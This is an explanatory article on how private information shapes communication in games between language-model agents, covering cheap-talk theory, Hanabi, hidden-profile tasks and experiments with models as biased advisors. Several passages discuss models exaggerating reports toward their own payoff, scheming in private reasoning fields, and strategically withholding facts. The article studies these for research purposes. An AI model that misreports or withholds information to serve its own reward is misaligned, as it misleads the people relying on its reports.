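# How private information makes communication strategic in games between language-model agents

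## Games in which each player sees only part of what is going on

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several decision-makers, called players, choose actions and the result for each depends on what the others choose. Chess, auctions, salary negotiations and price wars between two firms are all games. Both chess players see the whole board, but in the other games somebody usually knows something that somebody else does not. For example, a bidder knows what a painting is worth to her, and an employer knows how much money is left in the budget. Economists call this private information. It gives players a reason to talk, since a player who cannot see a fact may still hear about it from one who can. The listener also has reason to be careful, because the speaker may gain by distorting the facts.

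Researchers now study such situations with language-model agents as the players. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a continuation of a given text, called the prompt. An agent combines the model with software that describes the current situation in a prompt and turns the model's reply into a move. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work under the headings of players, strategies, payoffs and information. It points out that these players act through language, so what an agent can do is as open-ended as what it can say.

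### The formal game

The usual model is the partially observable stochastic game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it as a list of seven items, ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩:

- I is the set of players, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the set of states. A state describes how things really stand, including whatever no player can see.
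- b₀ gives the probability that the game starts in each state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that player i might receive.
- P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that the players' joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and produces the joint observation o, one part for each player.
- Rᵢ(s, a) is player i's reward.

In each stage of the game, all players act at once, the state changes, and each player receives a reward and its own observation. Each player tries to maximize its total reward. A strategy is a plan that names an action for every sequence of observations the player might receive. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of stages. With two actions and two possible observations per stage, a four-stage strategy covers 15 decision points, so each player has 32,768 possible strategies.

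Bernstein and colleagues tested their solution method on a game in which two network nodes share one channel. If both transmit at once, their messages collide. Neither node can see whether a message is waiting in the other's buffer, and each gets only a noisy signal of whether the last transmission went through. The nodes earn the same reward, so neither has a motive to deceive the other, but the problem is still hard because each must guess what the other is about to do.

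This definition of a game already covers messages, because speaking is one of the actions in Aᵢ and P adds the words to the observations of the players who can hear them. A whisper appears in one other player's observation, and an announcement appears in everyone's. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if they don't directly change anyone's reward, bind no one and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still matter a great deal by changing what listeners do.

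A player's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to what it cannot see. A single player can plan using only its belief about the current state. Bernstein and colleagues show that this is not enough when there are several players, because they share no common belief and each must also form a view of the others' plans. Formally, player i's belief is a probability distribution over combinations of a state and a plan for each other player.

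*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) splits each observation into a private part, which only one player receives, and a public part, which all players receive in a way that makes it obvious that all have received it. Speaking aloud in a group creates public information, and so does laying a card face up. Information that every player has is not necessarily public, because players may not know that the others have it. In the paper's example, a traveller knows that a friend would gladly fetch him from the airport, and the friend knows that he would like to be fetched. If they have never talked about it, he should probably take a taxi. A public announcement therefore changes both what players believe about the world and what they believe about each other's beliefs.

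### Four things that can be out of sight

The simplest kind of hidden information is a fact about the world, such as the next card in the deck or the condition of a used car. One player may have seen more than another.

A player's role or preferences can also be hidden, which gave theorists trouble for a long time. Suppose two competing firms do not know each other's costs. The price one firm sets depends on what it thinks the other's costs are, but also on what it thinks the other believes about its own costs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this endless regress by imagining that nature holds a lottery before play begins and draws a type for each player. A type includes everything private about the player, including its payoffs, its resources and what it knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type,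 but all of them know the odds of the lottery. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about a move that has already happened, which the older theory could handle. In a party game where the host deals out secret role cards, the lottery actually takes place. Outside the laboratory, players are not told the odds, and part of Harsanyi's work deals with players whose private estimates do not fit any common lottery.

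A third kind of secret is what a player has already done. In Werewolf, a hidden minority kills one player each night, and the majority tries to vote the killers out by day. The majority sees who died each morning but not who chose the victim.

A player's plans can be hidden even when everything else is visible. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated two-by-two games in which both players saw the full table of payoffs and every earlier move. In the basic version, the model lacked only the opponent's strategy, a fixed probability of choosing one action or the other, and had to infer it from the earlier moves. A player can still change its plan after announcing it, whereas a claim about a card is already true or false when the player makes it.

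### How an experimenter hides things from a language model

A model can draw only on its training and its prompt, so hiding a fact from it means leaving that fact out of the prompt. Each player in these experiments therefore gets its own prompt. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a nine-player game of Werewolf. Only a central program, the game engine, holds the true list of roles. Before each move, the software builds the player's context from four parts: the public history, the private history that player may see, the players' visible status (alive or dead), and the actions currently legal for that player. The private history includes teammates' names for werewolves and inspection results for the seer, a role that may inspect one player each night.

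"Speak" is one of eight listed actions, along with voting and the various night moves. What a player says enters the public history and appears in everyone's next prompt, so the shared transcript corresponds to the public observation in the formal game. Gao and colleagues separate private from public information in code rather than telling a model to ignore what it should not know. They also filter the replies, removing or rejecting text that accidentally leaks a role or looks like stray reasoning. This is sensible, but the recorded speeches are therefore the product of both the model and the filter, and a model that reveals its role by accident may look more discreet than it is.

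Experimenters use another device, the private reasoning field, to keep a model's plans hidden. The model writes down its thoughts before its public message, and the experimenter passes on only the message. The model can scheme in this field, and the researcher can compare its reasoning with what it says publicly. But ordinary chat software discards a model's reasoning after each turn, and Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that this can make a model answer wrongly about a secret it has chosen. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman and has silently chosen a word. The public transcript fits two words, and the player guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them. The right answer depends on the chosen word, but if the model sees only the transcript, the probability of each answer is the same whichever word it chose, so it cannot always be right in both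 cases. The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. It would not apply to an agent built to pick the same word every time, but a player would know that agent's secret after one finished game.

Baldelli and colleagues stopped conversations midway and split them into branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues. A host with a fixed word should say yes exactly once. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, as did agents with memory systems built for looking up past conversation, but a private notepad fed back into the prompt each turn restored consistency. The result applies to plans or lies that a model devised itself earlier in the game, but not to a card or role that the experimenter assigns, since the software can repeat it in every prompt. If an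 experiment keeps no private memory, the model has only the transcript to help it keep a lie consistent.

### What a message does to a belief

Call the player who knows something and speaks the sender, and the one who listens and acts the receiver. The receiver starts with a prior probability p(t) for each type t that the sender might be. Write q(m | t) for the probability that type t sends message m. Bayes' rule then gives the receiver's belief after hearing m:

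b(t | m) = p(t) × q(m | t) ÷ Σ p(t′) × q(m | t′)

where the sum runs over all types t′. The belief in t is proportional to the prior of t times the probability that t would say such a thing. What counts is whether some types are likelier than others to say it. A message is informative if its probability depends on what the sender knows; if every type would say the same words, hearing them changes nothing, however solemn they sound.

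A seller offers a good that is sound with probability 0.4. The buyer gains 10 if it buys a sound good, loses 10 if it buys an unsound one, and gets 0 if it walks away. Without more information, buying is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, so the buyer walks away. It would buy only if it believed the good was sound with probability above 0.5.

If the buyer can inspect the good, it buys when the good is sound, and the seller's claims about quality don't affect its decision. The buyer's expected payoff before the inspection is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

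Suppose the seller alone knows the good's quality and earns money only if the buyer ends up satisfied. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. A seller with a sound good wants the buyer to know it. A seller with a bad good is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because a disappointed buyer earns the seller nothing, and any small cost from an angry customer would make honesty strictly better. The report "sound" raises the buyer's belief that the good is sound from 0.4 to 1, "not sound" lowers it to 0, and the buyer again makes 4 on average. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give a cleaner example, in which a job applicant would be miserable in a job that did not suit her ability. She therefore wants the employer to think her able only if she is, so the employer can believe her.

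If the seller instead earns a commission on any sale, both types say "sound", so q is 1 for each. The belief after the message is 0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4, unchanged, and the buyer walks away. Lying only sometimes would not help the seller. If owners of bad goods said "sound" half the time, the belief after that word would be 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, and the buyer would buy. But then every owner of a bad good would want to say it every time, and the belief would return to 0.4. (A seller who could commit beforehand to a rate of lying would be playing a different game, persuasion with commitment.) Different words would not help either, because both types would use any phrase that produced a sale. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) state the general result that if the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever the truth, its messages carry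 no information in any equilibrium.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. When some players have private information, theorists usually also require that beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and call the result a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Lying half the time is not an equilibrium strategy for a seller with a bad good, because that seller would do better by always lying. Honest reporting is an equilibrium when the seller earns only from satisfied buyers, but the same game has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the seller's messages are unrelated to the truth and the buyer ignores them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the buyer learns nothing from the messages and the seller can't influence a buyer who ignores them. Every game of cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium.

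Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd between people who share a language and have no conflict of interest. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models presumably learn these ordinary meanings from human text, but experiments are needed to show how well they reason about the speaker's motives.

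We also can't assume that a model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Sobotka and colleagues compared what models said about hidden variables with what probes, which are simple statistical models, could extract from their internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the model's own statement for four of five hidden variables, including an opponent's card. The exception was a secret word, for which they had to use a cruder probe. The internal estimates gave too much weight to the earliest and latest observations and drifted further from Bayes' rule as play went on. Even so, acting optimally on these estimates would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. The three models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, are far from the strongest now available, so the size of these gaps may differ in stronger models. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a model's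 stated beliefs match its internal estimates, and its actions may not follow from either.

In the seller's case, the seller's report can decide the purchase because the buyer cannot inspect the good. The motive to mislead comes from the commission, since a seller who needs a satisfied customer has the same information but no reason to misreport it. A buyer who knows about the commission ignores the report, so even a seller with a sound good loses a sale that would have pleased both sides. Much real talk falls between full alignment and the conflict created by the commission, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that messages can be vague but still informative when the conflict of interest is limited.

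### Talk when the whole state is in view

Communication can be strategic even in games with no hidden facts, since players may still choose their words for the effect on others' beliefs and actions. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good place, 1 if they meet at the station, and nothing or less if they miss each other. Both know all this. If one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the other can believe her, because she wants him to believe it only if it is true, and once he does, going there is her best choice.

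The colleagues cannot see each other's plans. The claim that partial observability makes communication strategic is more informative if partial observability means hidden states, roles and past moves. If hidden plans also counted, any game with simultaneous moves would qualify, and the claim could hardly be false.

Conflicting interests also limit what communication can achieve in these games. Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that talk that has no direct effect on payoffs helps them coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly. In Farrell and Rabin's example of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker earns 8 and the other earns 5. A promise to work hard is then worthless, because slacking pays more whatever the other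 partner does.

The stag hunt is harder to judge. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag" would want to do so if the listener believed it. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would also want to be believed, because hunting rabbits yields 8 instead of 7 if the listener hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the statement therefore gives the listener no information about what the speaker will do. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talking would still lead both hunters to hunt stag.

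## Sharing information when everyone wants the same outcome

Choosing what to say can take strategy even when players all earn the same reward and have no reason to mislead one another. A sender has to work out what its partner does not know and how the partner will interpret a message, and it can often send only a few messages.

### Agreeing on what a signal means

Players who want the same outcome still need to agree on what a signal means. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a small game that isolates this problem. Alice sees whether the animal behind a wall is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. Both get 10 points if he is right, −10 if he is wrong, and 0.5 if he doesn't guess. Alice can end the game immediately, which gives each of them 1 point. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or signal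 without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off.

If both players take "on" to mean cat, they earn 10 every time, and the opposite code works just as well. Suppose Alice expects Bob to guess, and thinks he will read her signal correctly with probability q. Signalling earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which beats the sure 5 from removing the wall only if q is above 0.75. Strangers who haven't agreed on a code have no reason to be that confident.

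Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged in its reasoning that the choice of code was arbitrary, then chose "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Several models, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information even though they had every reason to want to be understood. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, sensibly removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent of the time when told that its partner was a copy of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, so newer models were not reliably better.

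Hayler and colleagues caution that the game cannot show whether agents reason poorly about their partner or fail to notice that no shared code exists. Pairs of agents consistently took the safe 5 once both had the same written principles for coordinating with strangers.

### A hint that means more than its words

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players see every hand but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third. The score is the number of cards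 successfully played, up to 25. Since there is no opponent, players have no reason to conceal information when they give hints.

Suppose the red stack stands at 1, the other stacks are empty, and Ana tells Ben that exactly one of his cards is red. Ben sees no other red cards, so his could be any of nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s or the 5. Only a 2 is playable, so if Ben takes the hint literally, the probability that he can play the card is 2/9, or 0.22. But he can also ask why Ana used a scarce token on this card now. Suppose he thinks she would give the hint with probability 0.9 if the card were playable and 0.1 if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives (2 × 0.9) ÷ (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 0.72, so he should probably play it.

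Ben infers that the card is a 2 from his expectations about Ana, who never said so. If she pointed at cards at random, his estimate would return to 0.22. Ana has to anticipate his inference too. If the card is the red 5 and she only wants to stop Ben from discarding it, her truthful hint could lead him to play it and lose the team a life. Experienced Hanabi players rely on many conventions, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) defines as regularities that give an action meaning beyond its direct effect.

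*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much this extra meaning matters. For each card played, it calculates the probability of failure from the literal hints and visible cards alone, then compares the average with the actual failure rate. It proves that the two converge over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. In 425 games between people on a public website, the calculated average was 31.4 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of plays failed. The site's community publishes a system of conventions, so the difference would presumably be smaller among casual players.

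The hinter also affects how often plays fail. When people played with a program that chose hints by the action it wanted them to take, 17.6 per cent of their plays failed. With a program that gave informative hints without considering intent, 34.4 per cent failed, although the literal risk was nearly the same.

Fukushima and colleagues paired versions of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 with a rule-based program that reads hints as signals to play or discard. The program's plays failed 11 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 40 to 48 per cent predicted from the hints' literal information alone. The models' hints therefore carried extra meaning, perhaps only because the models tended to point at playable cards. When the models received hints, they took few risks. For 96 per cent of the cards GPT-5.4 played, the literal information already made success certain, so these plays give almost no evidence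 of whether it understood its partner's intent. Only GPT-5.4-mini without step-by-step reasoning played many uncertain cards, and 77 per cent of them failed, close to the literal prediction of 72 per cent. The evidence is thin because most games stopped at a 30-round limit and each pairing was a single run of 50 games.

### How well language models play Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. Their basic prompt, Watson, described the table and what the hints had directly established. A richer prompt, Sherlock, added strategy advice, a list of the colours and numbers each card could still have, and an instruction to calculate probabilities. The sample prompt in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of planning and social reasoning tests, has a similar list,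 showing all five colours and all five numbers for a card that no hint has narrowed down.

Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with the basic prompt, and the others scored below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players and over 23 for specialised search programs.

The deduction aid helped some models and hurt others. Sherlock raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by 2.7 points on average, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. Nearly all the models without extended reasoning scored worse, Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 4.1 points. In ten runs of one five-player deal, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 with the *SPIN-Bench* prompt and 15.4 when Ramesh and colleagues deleted the lists of possible cards. It averaged 16.1 with the full Sherlock prompt, which restored the lists and added instructions to calculate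 with them, so having the right information in the prompt was evidently not enough to make a model use it.

In a third setting, Mycroft, the models had to make their own deductions and carry them forward in notes. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower than in the Sherlock setting, and o3 scored about 1.2 points lower. The lower scores reflect trouble keeping track of the game, since the players' goals had not changed.

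Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on positions from o3's games, using another model's ratings of the possible moves as rewards. With the Sherlock prompt, its score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini's. The trained model also did better in a game in which ten agents must guess numbers that add up to a hidden target. In the first of two trials, it won 73 per cent of games, up from 61. So at least part of the original shortfall was a lack of skill that training could correct.

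Mixed teams did better in Hanabi than one might expect from the cat-and-dog game. Replacing one o4-mini player with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points. One likely reason is that Hanabi hints, unlike light bulbs, always have a literal meaning that players can fall back on.

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied whether partners understood each other's hints. In five-player games with 14 models, they asked the hinter for its reason, the recipient for its interpretation, and the hinter again for the interpretation it expected. Another model then judged how well these answers matched. Success at inferring the hinter's reason correlated more strongly with the game score (r = 0.76) than success at predicting the recipient's interpretation (r = 0.58). A more capable model could be better at everything, so the correlation does not show that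 inferring intent causes higher scores. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 on a 100-point scale (7.5 out of 25). Ramesh and colleagues obtained much higher scores from the same model, which suggests that prompts and test procedures affect the results considerably.

### Facts that only one agent holds

A Hanabi player can see exactly what information a partner is missing, but in many group decisions nobody knows who is missing what. Social psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts its members hold privately.

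Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch, and each fact in a supplier's favor counts for one point. All three know that Birch is cheaper and delivers faster. Only agent 1 knows that Alder gives a longer guarantee, only agent 2 knows that Alder has spare capacity, and only agent 3 knows that Alder's parts fail less often. Each agent therefore counts two points for Birch and one for Alder, but their combined facts give Alder three points and Birch two.

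If agent 1 mentions the guarantee, agents 2 and 3 see a tie, while agent 1 still prefers Birch. The agents must share all three facts before everyone can see that Alder is better. Yet each agent has some reason to think that Birch's advantages outweigh its own fact, and if everyone praises Birch's price in the opening round, that will seem to confirm it.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents could usually solve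 with all the facts and rarely without all of them.

Across 15 models, groups with the facts split among their members reached 30.1 per cent accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent in groups, and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Human groups also fell short on three of the tasks, improving from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent through discussion, while individuals with all the facts reached 60.4 per cent.

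Li and colleagues then changed the discussion on 18 tasks to find out where it failed:

| Discussion format | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Gemini-2.5-Flash accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| First messages include every fact an agent holds | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |

The agents nearly always chose correctly once the facts were shared, so the main obstacle was getting agents to mention them. In the last format, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents then weigh the evidence and vote. This works without telling them that they have different information.

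On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents told to share everything reached 46.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.3 per cent for agents who had all the facts from the start. Accuracy fell when Li and colleagues extended the discussion from 15 rounds to 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven.

### Directing the discussion

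*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur et al., 2026) uses a controller to decide which agent should speak next and for what purpose. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each possible answer. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to score the discussion. The score falls with uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and early agreement on weak evidence, and rises with new facts. The controller can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or supply evidence. It assigns the first two tasks to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. It requests evidence from the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is the most likely to have unshared information.

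The software tries every request on a copy of the discussion before making one. If a challenge would improve the score by 0.3 and the best option, a request for evidence, would improve it by 0.5, the challenge has a regret of 0.2. The controller replaces any proposal whose regret exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold from earlier discussions so that regret stays below it with a chosen probability. This guarantee covers only the score after the next message, so it does not ensure a correct answer. Trying every option also takes many extra model calls.

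On hidden-profile tasks with 12 models, Babu and colleagues report that directed discussion led to higher accuracy than fixed or unstructured discussion. The directed groups sometimes outperformed groups in which every agent had all the evidence, so the method may improve how agents reason as well as what they share.

### Omissions without a motive

Cooperative groups can fail for reasons other than poor sharing. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 180 tasks in which agents had different information but shared a reward, and had to plan a menu or assign jobs. In the simplest menu task, groups of GPT-5.1 agents earned 96 per cent of the maximum reward, almost the same as one agent with all the information. When the guests' preferences were given as partial verbal descriptions, the groups earned 56 per cent and the single agent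 earned 91 per cent.

Other losses occurred after the discussion. In the job-assignment task, GPT-5.1 agents with access to a mathematical solver never adopted its final proposal exactly. They earned 76 per cent of the maximum, whereas the solver's proposals would have earned 97 per cent. But discussion could also correct mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini earned 50 per cent in groups with divided information and 41 per cent as a single agent with all of it.

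Although the agents in these experiments had nothing to gain from a partner's ignorance, they still left out decisive facts, sent uninformative signals and lost track of what they knew. If a similar model fails to mention a private fact in a negotiation, the omission alone is therefore weak evidence of strategy. A better test would give the same model the same facts and the same channel, first under shared rewards and then under conflicting ones. If the model omits the fact more often when doing so earns it a higher reward, the difference suggests strategic withholding. False statements need the same comparison, because Wang and colleagues found that agents with a common goal also misjudged the situation they were describing.

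## Messages that cost nothing and cannot be checked

A department head knows what a project will cost, and a finance director decides how much money to give it. The director wants to grant exactly what the project needs. The department head wants somewhat more, though not ten times more, since he would have to account for the surplus. Both want a big project to get more than a small one, and they disagree only about the size of the surplus. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender in this position can tell a receiver through cheap talk.

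### A sender who wants a little more

In the simplest version of their model, the state is a number w, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees w and sends a message. The receiver reads the message and picks an action a, also between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are:

- receiver: −(a − w)²
- sender: −(a − w − b)²

The receiver's best action is w, and the sender would like w + b. Both know the bias b, which measures how far their interests diverge. Each player's payoff falls with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one that player prefers, so a large miss lowers it much more than a small one. After any message, the receiver does best to choose the average of the states in which the sender would have sent it.

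Suppose b is 0.12, the sender always reports the true state, and the receiver believes every report. When w is 0.50, the sender wants the action 0.62 and can get it by reporting 0.62, so full honesty is not an equilibrium. The receiver could start subtracting 0.12 from every report, but then the sender would report 0.74. A private code that identified each state exactly would not help either, because a sender in state 0.50 could send the message for state 0.62.

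The sender chooses the message that leads to the action closest to w + b. If two neighbouring actions are 0.2 and 0.6, it prefers 0.2 when w + b is below 0.4 and 0.6 when w + b is above 0.4. Each action therefore corresponds to an unbroken interval of states.

These actions must also be at least 2b apart. If a₁ and a₂ are neighbouring actions, with a₁ the lower, and the sender is indifferent between them in state t, then t + b lies halfway between them. Every state that leads to a₁ is below t, and a₁ is the average of those states, so a₁ is at most t. The halfway point is therefore at least a₁ + b, and a₂ is at least a₁ + 2b. Only a limited number of such actions fit between 0 and 1, so the sender can report only which of a few intervals contains w. Crawford and Sobel proved a similar result for a much wider class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information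 Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and repairs errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

### Why each interval is longer than the last

Let the boundaries between the intervals be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on, up to 1. A receiver who hears that w lies between two boundaries chooses the midpoint. At the boundary tⱼ, the sender must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above:

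tⱼ + b = ½ × [(tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2 + (tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives:

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. A sender just below a boundary is tempted to overstate but doesn't, because the next message up covers such a wide range that the receiver would choose a higher action than the sender wants.

With b = 0.12, each interval must be 0.48 longer than the last. If there are two intervals, their lengths t and t + 0.48 must add up to 1, so t is 0.26. (In general, the boundary in the two-interval case is ½ − 2b.) The sender says "low" when w is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above, and the receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary, the sender wants 0.38, which is halfway between those two responses.

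The messages are crude. In state 0.30, the sender wants 0.42 and says "high" because 0.63 is closer to 0.42 than 0.13 is. The receiver then picks an action more than twice the true state. The sender would not stick to a split into equal halves. The receiver would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a sender in state 0.45, who wants 0.57, would say "high" even though that state is in the lower half.

Three messages are impossible at this bias. The intervals would have lengths t, t + 0.48 and t + 0.96, which already add up to more than 1 before t counts for anything. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is:

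N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For b = 0.12, the expression inside them is 1.60, which rounds up to two intervals. At b = 0.01 there can be seven. Once b reaches 0.25 there is only one interval, which is babbling.

There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, so the theory limits how much the sender can convey but does not predict how much it will. Crawford and Sobel did show that, before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. At b = 0.12, moving from babbling to two messages cuts the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.035 and the sender's from 0.098 to 0.050. If the sender could tell the truth and be believed, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender only 0.014, but the sender's incentive to exaggerate prevents this.

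### Language models as biased advisors

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the sender's part in this game to eight language models. They gave each model w to six decimal places, the bias and the sender's payoff rule, and requested one short message without an explanation. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt contained only the rules, another included an instruction to maximize the model's own payoff, and another stressed accurate and honest communication. They tested each model on the same 200 states for every combination of bias and wording. Later additions brought the total to 39,569 calls.

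Hasani Balyani and colleagues registered their plan in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3.

The receiver was a statistical program, called the decoder, rather than a language model. It used four-fifths of the messages to estimate how the numbers in them related to the true states, then used that estimate to choose actions for the remaining fifth. It repeated this with a different fifth each time until it had chosen an action for every message.

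Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and using mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Identifying the right bin takes 4.32 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The score is the fraction of those 4.32 bits that the decoded message provides, so full revelation scores 1 and babbling scores 0. At b = 0.12, the two-interval equilibrium provides 0.79 bits and scores 0.18.

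| Bias | Most intervals possible | Score in that equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The averages exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required format in 16.4 per cent of its calls. The other models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still over-revealed by a factor of 1.8 at the smallest positive bias and 4.5 at the largest. Telling them to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

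Most messages were the state, w, plus the bias, b. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of messages fell within 0.002 of w + b. In state 0.50 with a bias of 0.12, the typical message would be "0.62". A receiver that knows this rule can subtract 0.12 to recover the state, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Perfectly regular exaggeration would score 1, so the falling averages mean that some messages departed from the rule.

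It is hard to say whether "0.62" is a lie, because the prompt did not define what a number in a message would stand for. The model may have been misreporting the state or openly requesting an action. A receiver that took the number at face value would choose 0.62, the sender's preferred action. The score therefore measures how much a well-informed receiver could learn from a message, which can fully reveal the state and still mislead a receiver that takes it literally.

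Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people, too, often revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, though they revealed less as their interests diverged from the receiver's. One possible reason is that people dislike lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this dislike to the model by having lies directly lower the sender's payoff.

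### Whether the models could have been vaguer

A model might say too much because it can't work out the intervals or because it doesn't try to. To separate capability from propensity, Hasani Balyani and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that the equilibrium divides the range into a given number of intervals, but left the model to find the boundaries. They then checked whether each message named a correct interval containing the true state. At b = 0.04, for example, the correct boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51.

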